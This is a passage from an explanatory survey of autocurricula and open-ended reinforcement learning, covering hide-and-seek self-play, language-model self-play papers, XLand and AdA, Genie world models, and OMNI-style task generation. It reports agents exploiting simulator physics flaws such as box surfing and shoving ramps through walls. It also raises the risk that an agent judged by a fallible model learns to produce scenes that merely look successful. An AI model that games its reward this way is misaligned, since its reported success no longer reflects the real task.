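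## Using other agents as the curriculum: hide-and-seek and self-play

The teachers described so far make training harder by building or choosing levels. In a competitive game, the levels can stay the same because an opponent that is also learning makes the game harder as the student improves.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go. One player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones block black's expansion, produces a game that people have studied for millennia, even though the board is the same.

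Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learning process generates it without anyone redesigning the environment. They define a challenge as any change in how well one policy does compared with others. A player can meet new situations without deliberately exploring, because even when it keeps playing the policy that has worked best, its opponent changes what that policy leads to.

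"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" distinguishes exogenous challenges, which come from rivals, as in Go, from endogenous challenges, which come from conflicts within a group. For example, each herder on a common pasture gains by adding animals until the grass runs out, and one herder's restraint is too small to help. The group can agree to punish overgrazing, but then each herder would rather leave enforcement to the others. Because solving one problem creates the next, cooperation can also produce an autocurriculum.

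### The rules of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment with an exogenous autocurriculum, a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated three-dimensional arena with movable boxes and ramps, and fixed walls whose layout changes between episodes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place.

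An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, nobody earns any reward and the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. At each later step, every hider gets +1 if all hiders are hidden from the seekers and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. If the seekers see a hider during 44 of the remaining 144 steps, each hider's total is 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker's is −56. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

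The agents learned by self-play, training against copies of themselves with the standard algorithm PPO. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory and received no information about objects it couldn't see. During training, however, the network that predicted the return could use the positions of hidden objects and agents. According to *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's own account of the project, scale was critical. Agents trained on batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples never reached the fourth of the six strategies in the episodes allowed. With the default batch of 64,000, Baker and colleagues' agents reached it after about 132 million episodes and 34 hours of training.

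### Six strategies

The strategies appeared in the following order. The episode counts are approximate and vary between runs.

1. **Running and chasing (from the start).** Hiders run away and seekers pursue them.
2. **Shelters (25 million episodes).** Hiders use boxes and walls to barricade themselves in. They also learn to pass boxes to one another so that they can block the exits in time.
3. **Ramps (100 million).** Seekers push a ramp against the shelter, climb it and jump in.
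4. **Ramp defence (110 million).** Hiders use the preparation phase to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, or take them into the shelter.
5. **Box surfing (380 million).** Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. They then ride the box to the shelter and look over the wall.
6. **Surf defence (458 million).** Hiders lock the boxes as well before the seekers can move.

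The count for the last strategy comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the researchers. After the ramp defence, they suspected that the agents had finished developing. Box surfing came about 270 million episodes later, a gap more than twice as long as all the training before it. So a long plateau in such a system is weak evidence that it has run out of new behaviour.

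### Flaws in the physics

Box surfing works because an agent in the simulator moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't standing on the floor. When it stands on a box and grips it, the force moves both. The designers had not known that their environment allowed this.

The agents found other flaws too. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list, when the designers had not penalized leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* reports that hiders also permanently removed ramps by shoving them through the walls at a certain angle.

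These tricks can earn the agents reward just as building a shelter does. Competition also makes the agents more likely to find flaws in the simulator, because a losing team benefits from anything that works. This is useful for testing a simulator, but a strategy that depends on pushing ramps through walls will not work on a physical robot.

### Whether this was tool use

The agents did use objects as tools in the ordinary sense. A seeker moves a ramp to a wall because the ramp makes its next action possible, and no reward was given specifically for using ramps. But the designers supplied the ramp, the box, and the actions for grabbing and locking. Hiders also needed 25 million episodes, or about 6 billion time steps, before they built shelters. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution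 does, or to produce agents that can solve unfamiliar problems on the spot.

Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulator, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents pretrained by curiosity.

| New task | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
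| Lock boxes in the correct order | Slightly better than both |
| Move boxes onto marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count objects that have moved out of view | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

The shelter result is the most informative because the agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the skill was entangled with the rest of the game and hard to separate by further training. They suspect the gains on the other tasks came from reusing the network's representation of objects. This evidence suggests the agents had learned to use boxes in hide-and-seek, with little sign of a general ability to build things. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

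The curiosity-trained agents used count-based exploration, which counts an agent's visits to each state and rewards it for reaching rare ones. Agents learned to move boxes to new places when the count covered only box positions, but interacted with objects less meaningfully when it covered everything they could observe. The researchers conclude that competition is a more scalable way to produce skills that people recognize as relevant.

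This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards competition. Building a shelter earns reward in hide-and-seek, while a count-based agent gets no more reward for a shelter than for any equally unusual arrangement of boxes. The researchers also judged the behaviour partly by whether people could interpret it. Count-based exploration, like novelty search, depends heavily on how researchers choose to describe a state, so a better description might have narrowed the gap.

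### How competition stops producing progress

An autocurriculum can go in circles. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version only against the version before it, and the first version always plays rock. The second version learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so a chart of those results would show constant improvement, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

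Larger games can cycle in the same way if a program forgets how to beat its old opponents. The usual remedy, Leibo and colleagues write, is to train against a large and varied set of past policies as well as the latest one. In one method they describe, Policy Space Response Oracles, the program keeps a table of how its stored policies do against one another. It works out the equilibrium mixture of those policies, trains a new policy to beat the mixture, and adds that policy to the table. In rock-paper-scissors this takes three steps:

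1. The table holds only rock, so the best reply is paper.
2. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, since it beats rock and draws with itself. The best reply is scissors.
3. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Every reply now averages zero, so there is nothing to add.

The program has stopped cycling, but its curriculum has also ended. Leibo and colleagues expect this in any game with few strategies, where competition should settle near a Nash equilibrium. Games such as Go have so many strategies that self-play can keep finding new ones for much longer. Hide-and-seek is in between. Baker and colleagues accept that its space of strategies is bounded, and they doubt that it will yield more than the six unless somebody extends the environment, which training against past opponents doesn't do.

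Learning agents can also get stuck on a single poor strategy. Suppose two robots get 1 point each when both go to the left room, 10 each when both go to the right, and nothing when they separate. Once both have learned to go left, a robot that tries the right room alone gets nothing, so further training reinforces the worse choice. Training with past partners doesn't help if they all went left too. Leibo and colleagues point to Malthusian reinforcement learning, which disrupts such habits by letting successful groups grow. As the groups compete for limited resources, old solutions stop working.

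### Language models that play against themselves

Self-play has since become a way to train language models. A model can play both sides of a text game, and the game's rules determine the winner, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. They tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and the others in science and general knowledge. The table gives average scores in percent. For comparison, it includes models they trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

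| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models that gained 8 points or more are base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The other two had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step, and they gained 2 points or less. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 percent, almost as high as all three games together did, even though such a small game leaves little room for a long arms race. A likely explanation is that self-play mostly taught the base models to reason in writing before they answer, which other kinds of training also teach.

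Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the changing opponent. Training against a random player made the model collapse, and training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, brought smaller gains on the question sets. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, while its win rate in self-play, against a copy from 16 steps earlier, stayed between 50 and 52 percent. They interpret the steady rate as a sign that the opponent improved along with the model. A model that had stopped learning would also show that rate, so the scores on outside questions are better evidence of improvement.

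Self-play also needed a correction for the advantage of moving first. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each game and seat, and subtracts that average from each new result to get the model's reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win from that seat counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning questions fell.

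The evidence that skills carried over between games is less clear than the headline results suggest. A poker specialist won 91.7 percent of its games of Pig Dice, an unfamiliar game of chance, against specialists in the other two training games. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three specialists won more than 97 percent of their Pig Dice games, and so did an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Averaged over six games against Gemini, the model trained on all three games won 59.5 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model won 57.6 percent.

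### Disputed gains

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that only work in one game. A poker player may fold because a bet usually means a strong hand, or because it has listed the cases and calculated the expected value of each. Stratagem uses GPT-4 to judge the reasoning and changes the training signal to

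(game result − average for that seat) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ is higher for more abstract reasoning and ψ is positive if the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game.

When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base, the trained model solved 45 percent of the AMC-23 competition problems, compared with 50 percent for the untrained model and 60 percent for Stratagem. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so SPIRAL's apparent loss is only two problems, but Liu and colleagues reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 percent on the same set. Stratagem's scores are close to those originally reported for SPIRAL, including 76 versus 78.2 percent on the MATH500 problems. The papers therefore disagree mainly about whether SPIRAL's gains can be reproduced, and it is hard to tell how much the GPT-4 judge adds.

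In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that self-play contributes less than imitation. They first trained each model to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself, and then applied self-play. Their averages cover 13 sets of questions, so they are not comparable with SPIRAL's.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
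| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The gain could be larger for an untrained base model, since imitation may already have taught these models much of what self-play would. Games were not essential to the improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 percent by imitating the same large model on ordinary reasoning problems, and Mistral-Nemo reached 53.7 percent, which was better than it did with games. Keeping the games but removing the written reasoning left all four models worse than before, which suggests that the reasoning transfers more than the moves do.

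GameSmith uses 29 families of games, most of them written by a language model. SPIRAL's running averages worked poorly with this variety because, with hundreds of variants, each average was based on few games and soon went out of date. Scores rose briefly and then fell well below the starting point for most of the run. Li and colleagues instead combined the current batch's results with a prediction based on the game's rules and size, which did better than the running averages on all four models.

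The range of games mattered more than the amount of play, at least in the imitation stage. With the number of recorded games fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 59.1 to 63.5 percent. With all 29 families, recording more than about 1,000 games brought no further improvement.

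## Training one agent across a vast task space: XLand and AdA

Varying the rules, as well as the arena and the opponents, is one way to get past the limited strategies of a single game such as hide-and-seek. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They used XLand, a space of three-dimensional games, to train a single agent to play games it had never seen.

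### How XLand builds a task

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world is a walled arena of grid tiles, with ramps between floors of different heights. Players can carry its cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, which are black, purple or yellow. Up to three players take part. Each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting place.

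The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, or the opposite of one of these. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can list several options joined by "or". A player earns one point for every step in which at least one of its options is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent sees a first-person picture and its own goal, but not its reward or anyone else's goal.

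Here is a task composed by hand:

- **World:** a nine-by-nine arena with a purple sphere on the upper floor, one ramp, and a yellow pyramid at the bottom.
- **Agent's goal:** (hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow pyramid) or (see the opponent and not be seen by it).
- **Opponent's goal:** hold the purple sphere.
- **Opponent's policy:** an earlier agent that heads straight for the sphere.

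If the agent carries the sphere to the pyramid by step 300 and stays there, it earns about 600 points. If the opponent gets the sphere first, the agent can follow behind it and earn points from the second option. If the opponent never moves, the agent only has to stand behind it. Changing the opponent's policy therefore creates a different problem in the same world and game.

The number of possible tasks in XLand grows quickly as relations are combined. There are about 100 relations and their opposites, or about 200 in all. An option with three different relations can take 161,700 × 2³ forms, or about 1.3 million. Combining three such options in a goal gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ possible goals, and two players with a goal each give about 10³⁵ games. Stooke and colleagues put the figure higher, at more than 10³⁷. A nine-by-nine arena also has more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

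Many of these tasks are almost the same, however. Replacing purple with yellow throughout a game counts as making a new one, but Stooke and colleagues assume that colour hardly affects difficulty.

### Nested training processes

The training system has four processes, each running inside the next. The innermost is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's network. The network predicts the return from each option in the goal and focuses on the option with the highest prediction. In one test, an agent was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The predicted return for another option, placing the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead.

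Around this runs a filter that decides which tasks the agent trains on. For each proposed task, the agent plays ten episodes and so does a control player that acts at random. Stooke and colleagues give some example thresholds. The agent must beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten episodes and never score above 450, and the random player must average less than 5. These thresholds would sort four made-up tasks as follows:

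| Task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere in plain view | 700 to 850 | 3 | Rejected as too easy |
| Hold a sphere behind three ramps | All 0 | 0 | Rejected as too hard |
| Hold a sphere up one ramp | 20 to 300 | 1 | Accepted |
| Stay out of a wandering player's sight | 250 to 440 | 200 | Rejected because random play does well |

Thresholds this strict would also reject a task where the agent scores zero in half its attempts, even though that task would have the highest learnability score.

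Thresholds that help early in training may hold an agent back later, so the third process, population-based training, tunes them. It runs several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. When one agent is clearly better than another, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changes the copy's settings.

The outermost process starts a new generation of agents, which first learn to imitate the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. That earlier agent also joins the pool of opponents and partners. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations. In the first two, agents earned points for making their goal true, then false, then true again, which encouraged them to move things around. The ordinary reward discourages moving things, because an agent that can't see its reward might disturb an arrangement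 that is already earning points.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from roughly 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. Each agent ran at about 50,000 steps per second on eight of Google's TPU chips, and at that speed 200 billion steps take about 46 days.

### Comparing scores across tasks

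Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's score on each task by the score of the best mixture of agents trained so far, which they calculate as a Nash equilibrium. An agent that earns 30 points where the best mixture earns 40 gets 75 percent. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect the easy tasks, because an agent might earn 850 points for holding a nearby sphere but only 40 for winning one from a strong opponent.

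They then order these percentages from the worst game to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile in that range and better at one or more. An agent that excels at 40 percent of games but scores zero on the rest would rank below an agent with modest scores on every game.

The final agent scored at least one point on 95 percent of the 11,746 generated test tasks. Scores were measured relative to earlier agents rather than perfect play, so they could exceed 100 percent. The agent's 10th percentile score was 82 percent, and its median was 112 percent. The filter contributed the most to these results. In a separate experiment, removing it lowered the 10th percentile by about 65 percent, while removing population-based training lowered it by about 20 percent.

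No agent ever scored on the remaining tasks, which Stooke and colleagues examined and judged impossible. Nearly all required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one had a physics bug. The abstract's claim that the agent scores in every humanly solvable evaluation level rests on this judgment. The claim covers only the generated test set, and scoring means satisfying the goal for at least one of 900 time steps.

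### Hide-and-seek and other held-out games

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 test tasks by hand. In hide-and-seek, the final agent followed its opponent closely when seeking. When hiding, it often went up a ramp and kept to the far side of the platform. In capture the flag, it usually found its way home with the opponent's cube, while an agent from the previous generation often got lost.

To see how hide-and-seek skills developed, the researchers took 13 snapshots of the final agent during training and played every pair against each other in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking. The agent had never trained on the game or against these snapshots, but it had trained on tasks where it had to see another player who was pursuing some other goal. The improvement is good evidence that skills carry over between related games.

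Other tests required improvisation. In an arena with no ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. In another test, it had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds before it found an arrangement that worked. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

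The agent never scored on some of the hand-designed tasks:

- **Crossing a chasm:** it had to build a ramp across, but it fell in and could not get out.
- **Climbing several floors:** it could sometimes build one ramp, but not the several that these tasks required.
- **Leading another player:** the other player would follow it to the right floor, but it never discovered this.

On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the agent initially earned about 39 percent of the 900-point maximum. After 30 minutes of further training on each task, it earned 77 percent, compared with 9 percent for agents trained from scratch for the same time. It also learned to lead the other player.

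### AdA: adapting within a few attempts

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), that improves over a few attempts at a new task without any change to its network weights.

The version of XLand used to train AdA adds rules that transform objects, and these rules may be hidden from the agent. Suppose the agent's goal is to hold a black cube, but the arena contains none. One hidden rule replaces a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid with a black cube when they touch. Another makes the sphere disappear when it touches a purple wall. The agent has to experiment to find the right pair, and a wrong guess can make the goal impossible to reach in that attempt.

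Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The arena then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, each episode had one to six trials of the same task. An agent that used the early trials to explore could earn more in the later ones, so reinforcement learning favoured networks that explored and remembered what they found. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the training produces a network that can itself learn.

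AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. It covers about 1,800 time steps, enough for six trials of the maximum length. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, did not adapt in these tasks. Giving it a way to look up stored memories removed most of the difference in performance between it and the Transformer.

Bauer and colleagues drew training tasks from a pool of 25 billion and compared several ways of choosing among them. They also varied the other parts of the system:

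| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Curriculum: random tasks, an XLand-style filter, or level replay | Both curricula did much better than random tasks, and level replay did best, especially with more trials |
| Network size: 6 to 265 million Transformer parameters | Larger networks did better, especially with more trials and on their weaker tasks |
| Task pool: 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave better results, and the larger network gained more from it |
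| Distillation: a 265-million-parameter network with or without a smaller teacher | Without the teacher it did much worse than a 23-million-parameter network, and with the teacher it did clearly better |

The teacher guided only the first 4 billion steps. Distillation also helped when the teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training. Bauer and colleagues suspect that a network learns poor internal representations early in training, and that a new student can avoid them.

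Bauer and colleagues used one training run per setting in these comparisons, which they justify by the small differences they saw between repeated runs. The larger task pool had both more worlds and more games, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. The researchers also note that the largest network may not be the best choice for a given amount of computation.

### The comparison with people

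AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80 percent of 1,000 generated test tasks. Bauer and colleagues then compared it with human players on 30 tasks the team had designed by hand. Both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human scores, particularly over the first few trials. AdA failed one task that people solved, which required using an object as a tool to move another, but it solved a task called Small Workstation that people failed, probably because it needed precise control.

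The comparison is better evidence of how quickly AdA improves than of how its skill compares with a person's. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore also present the results with each side's scores divided by its own maximum, but that removes any difference in overall skill. They also used results on the hand-designed tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, so those tasks were not a completely fresh test, even though AdA never trained on them.

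### What "generally capable" covers

All XLand tasks share the same controls, physics, small set of shapes and colours, and language for stating goals. The generated test tasks also come from nearly the same process as the training tasks. High scores on these tests are strong evidence that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a new kind of object or a different way of moving.

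The failures fit this interpretation. XLand's training worlds had no inescapable pits, and the agent walked into one in the chasm task. Using one object to move another was extremely rare in AdA's training tasks, and AdA couldn't do it. Bauer and colleagues showed AdA human demonstrations, which helped on some tasks but did not overcome the limits of its training tasks.

The original XLand's goal language is also limited. Reward depends only on the current state of the environment, so no goal can require the agent to touch the red floor before the blue floor. AdA's transformation rules make ordered steps possible, but people had to add those rules because the system can't extend its own task space.

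### What outsiders can check

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides an open-source environment that combines XLand's variety of tasks with simple grid worlds. It includes millions of ready-made tasks, and its basic agents train at millions of steps per second. At one million steps per second, the 100 billion steps of AdA's main single-player run would take about 28 hours, although a network as large as AdA's would run far more slowly.

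Outside researchers can use it to test the claims about curricula, task variety and memory. Rutherford and colleagues found that SFL did better there than level replay and random tasks. This supports DeepMind's view that the choice of tasks matters, but it also suggests that AdA's best curriculum may not be the best available. A grid world can't test how AdA handles three-dimensional physics and camera images, or how it compares with people.

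### Worlds generated by neural networks

People wrote XLand's physics and chose its objects. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, could remove some of that work by simulating scenes that nobody has programmed. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a text prompt and lets a user or an agent move through it. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, Genie 3 produced 24 frames per second and took up to a minute of earlier detail into account, but agents had a limited range of actions and simulations with several agents were unreliable.

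Google DeepMind (2025) generated Genie 3 worlds for its SIMA agent to test whether the worlds would suit future training. The current version, SIMA 2, follows instructions in three-dimensional games using a keyboard and mouse. According to InfoQ (2025), DeepMind built it by further training Gemini Flash-Lite, one of its general-purpose models, on a mixture of data chosen to preserve the model's existing abilities. SIMA 2 therefore starts with broad knowledge that XLand's agents lacked.

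SIMA 2 can also practise new tasks without human examples. According to The Decoder, Gemini first provides examples and feedback, and SIMA 2 then generates its own training data and evaluates its performance. DeepMind says SIMA 2 adapted to unfamiliar Genie 3 worlds and completed tasks in them, but that it still struggles with long sequences of steps and has limited memory.

XLand can check whether the agent is holding a purple sphere because the simulator records the position of every object. Genie 3 generates images and isn't given the agent's goal, so another model has to judge whether the agent succeeded, and that model can make mistakes. If it does, the agent may learn to produce scenes that merely look successful.

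Speed is another obstacle. A single Genie 3 world running at 24 frames per second would need about 130 years to generate 100 billion frames. Many worlds can run in parallel, but each needs a lot of computing power. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced wider access for paying subscribers in the United States, with sessions limited to 60 seconds. Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026) attributes this limit to the cost of generating worlds in real time.

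Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a research preview for a small group of testers. The Indian Express article *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that users can add people or objects by typing while the simulation runs, and that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Two minutes is enough for one XLand episode, but six of AdA's longest trials would together take four. The article describes the two-minute limit as double Genie 3's, but DeepMind had described Genie 3 as consistent for multiple minutes, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

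The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds that details can still drift in longer simulations. It also describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. DeepMind says that worlds like these could train agents such as SIMA, which is a weaker claim than that they already produce better agents.

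Independent evidence is scarce. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* reported that SIMA 2 already used Genie as a training ground and that the self-driving company Waymo used it to simulate streets. The article also reported that Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager, found soft textures and unstable geometry in the scenes he generated in informal trials. He did not test whether agents learn anything useful in them. To find out, researchers could train identical agents in generated worlds and in a conventional simulator, with the same computing budget for each, and then test them in a third environment that neither has seen.

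## Having language models propose tasks and write environments

XLand contains an enormous number of tasks, but many of them are almost the same. Any generator with a large enough range has this problem, and choosing tasks of the right difficulty doesn't solve it. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. The agent can learn each new arrangement, so a teacher that selects tasks only by difficulty can keep assigning them.

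Novelty search has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written formulas for what is interesting tend to fail like this once a system optimizes them. They use a language model to judge interest instead, because such models have trained on vast amounts of text in which people describe what interests or bores them.

### OMNI's model of interestingness

OMNI first looks for tasks where the agent's success rate is changing. It keeps two running averages of the success rate on each task, one slower to react than the other, and treats the gap between them as learning progress. The gap is close to zero for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks it always fails. A falling success rate also counts as progress, so the agent practises skills it is starting to forget.

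OMNI then tells a language model, called the model of interestingness, which tasks the agent already does well and has it label each of the others as interesting or uninteresting. OMNI multiplies the training weight of each uninteresting task by 0.001. Suppose learning progress alone would split the training equally between "collect six wood" and "make a stone pickaxe". If the model labels the first task uninteresting, the pickaxe task gets 99.9 percent of the training.

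Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They labelled 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 dull ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. GPT-3 was the judge. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time.

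| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned, out of the 105 possible ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the model of interestingness | 14 | 82 |

The filter even helped agents learn more of the dull tasks, probably because the interesting ones taught the skills that the dull ones needed. However, the test was easy for GPT-3, which only had to notice that the dull tasks repeated interesting ones with a different number. OMNI also did better when the dull tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. These results are good evidence that a language model can filter out redundant tasks, but weak evidence that it can tell which of two quite different tasks is more worth learning.

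### OMNI-EPIC: writing the environment too

In Crafter, people had supplied both the game and the list of tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models propose tasks and write the simulated worlds for them, as Python code for a physics simulator called PyBullet. The learner is a simulated R2-D2 robot that can move, turn and jump. Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The system picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, both learned and failed. A language model uses them as examples and describes a new task in words.
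2. **Write.** A language model turns the description into code for the world, the reward and the end of an episode. It also writes a separate function that checks for success. If the code doesn't compile, the model sees the error messages and can try again, up to five times.
3. **Check for interest.** A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is dull.
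4. **Train.** A copy of the agent that learned the most similar task trains on the new one.
5. **Archive.** If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive as learned. If it fails, the language model revises the environment, for example by simplifying the world. After a set number of failed attempts, the task joins the archive as failed.

In one of five short runs, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six. They had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also learned to cross. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks.

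Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations without training any agents, assuming that every task could be learned. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but the system later proposed moving platforms, buttons and levers. Versions without the archive or the model of interestingness produced less variety. These longer runs show how varied the proposals can be, but not whether an agent could learn them. Each agent is a specialist, as in POET, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that the agents can do one another's tasks.

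### Dreaming in Code

OMNI-EPIC collects interesting tasks without aiming at any particular skill. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses generated code to make one agent better at one difficult game, Craftax. Craftax is a more complex relative of Crafter in which players make tools and armour and fight their way down through a series of floors. Agents usually improve quickly and then stall, because they rarely survive long enough to practise the later parts.

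In this system, a level is a Python program that modifies Craftax. It can place terrain, creatures and resources, give the agent starting equipment, and change rules such as how much damage an attack does. It also sets a goal made up of the game's achievements. The program produces a new layout in every episode.

A language model, Qwen3-235B, makes each new level by modifying an earlier one, called its parent. The agent must succeed on the parent at least half the time, and on each of the parent's existing children less than a quarter of the time. This second condition directs the search towards branches that haven't yet led anywhere. The system picks among the eligible levels in proportion to their learnability scores, p(1 − p), as in this made-up archive:

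| Level | Success rate | Success rates of its children | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | No children | 27% |
| B | 60% | 10% and 15% | 73% |
| C | 80% | 40% | Not eligible |
| D | 30% | No children | Not eligible |

Qwen3 receives the parent's description and the agent's results on both the parent and ordinary Craftax. It describes a new level in words and then writes the code. A short trial run filters out programs that crash. In OMNI-EPIC, the model tries to repair these programs, but Mitsides and colleagues found that repairs used too much computation to be worthwhile, so they generate spare candidates instead. The agent spends 20 percent of its training in ordinary Craftax and the rest on new levels and on archived levels chosen by Prioritized Level Replay.

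The agent also needs a reason to pursue each level's goal. Craftax gives frequent rewards for simple actions like eating, and without an extra incentive the agent collected those and ignored the goal. Success rates were then low even on levels that weren't hard, which gave the language model misleading feedback about what to write next. Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in ordinary Craftax.

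They trained eight agents with each method for 2 billion steps and tested them on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. The average return was 48.55, about 17 percent higher than the best baseline's 41.59. (The project page by Mitsides and colleagues lists slightly lower results, including a gain of 16 percent.) The difference was larger for achievements that come later in the game:

| Achievement | Dreaming in Code | Best baseline |
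|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

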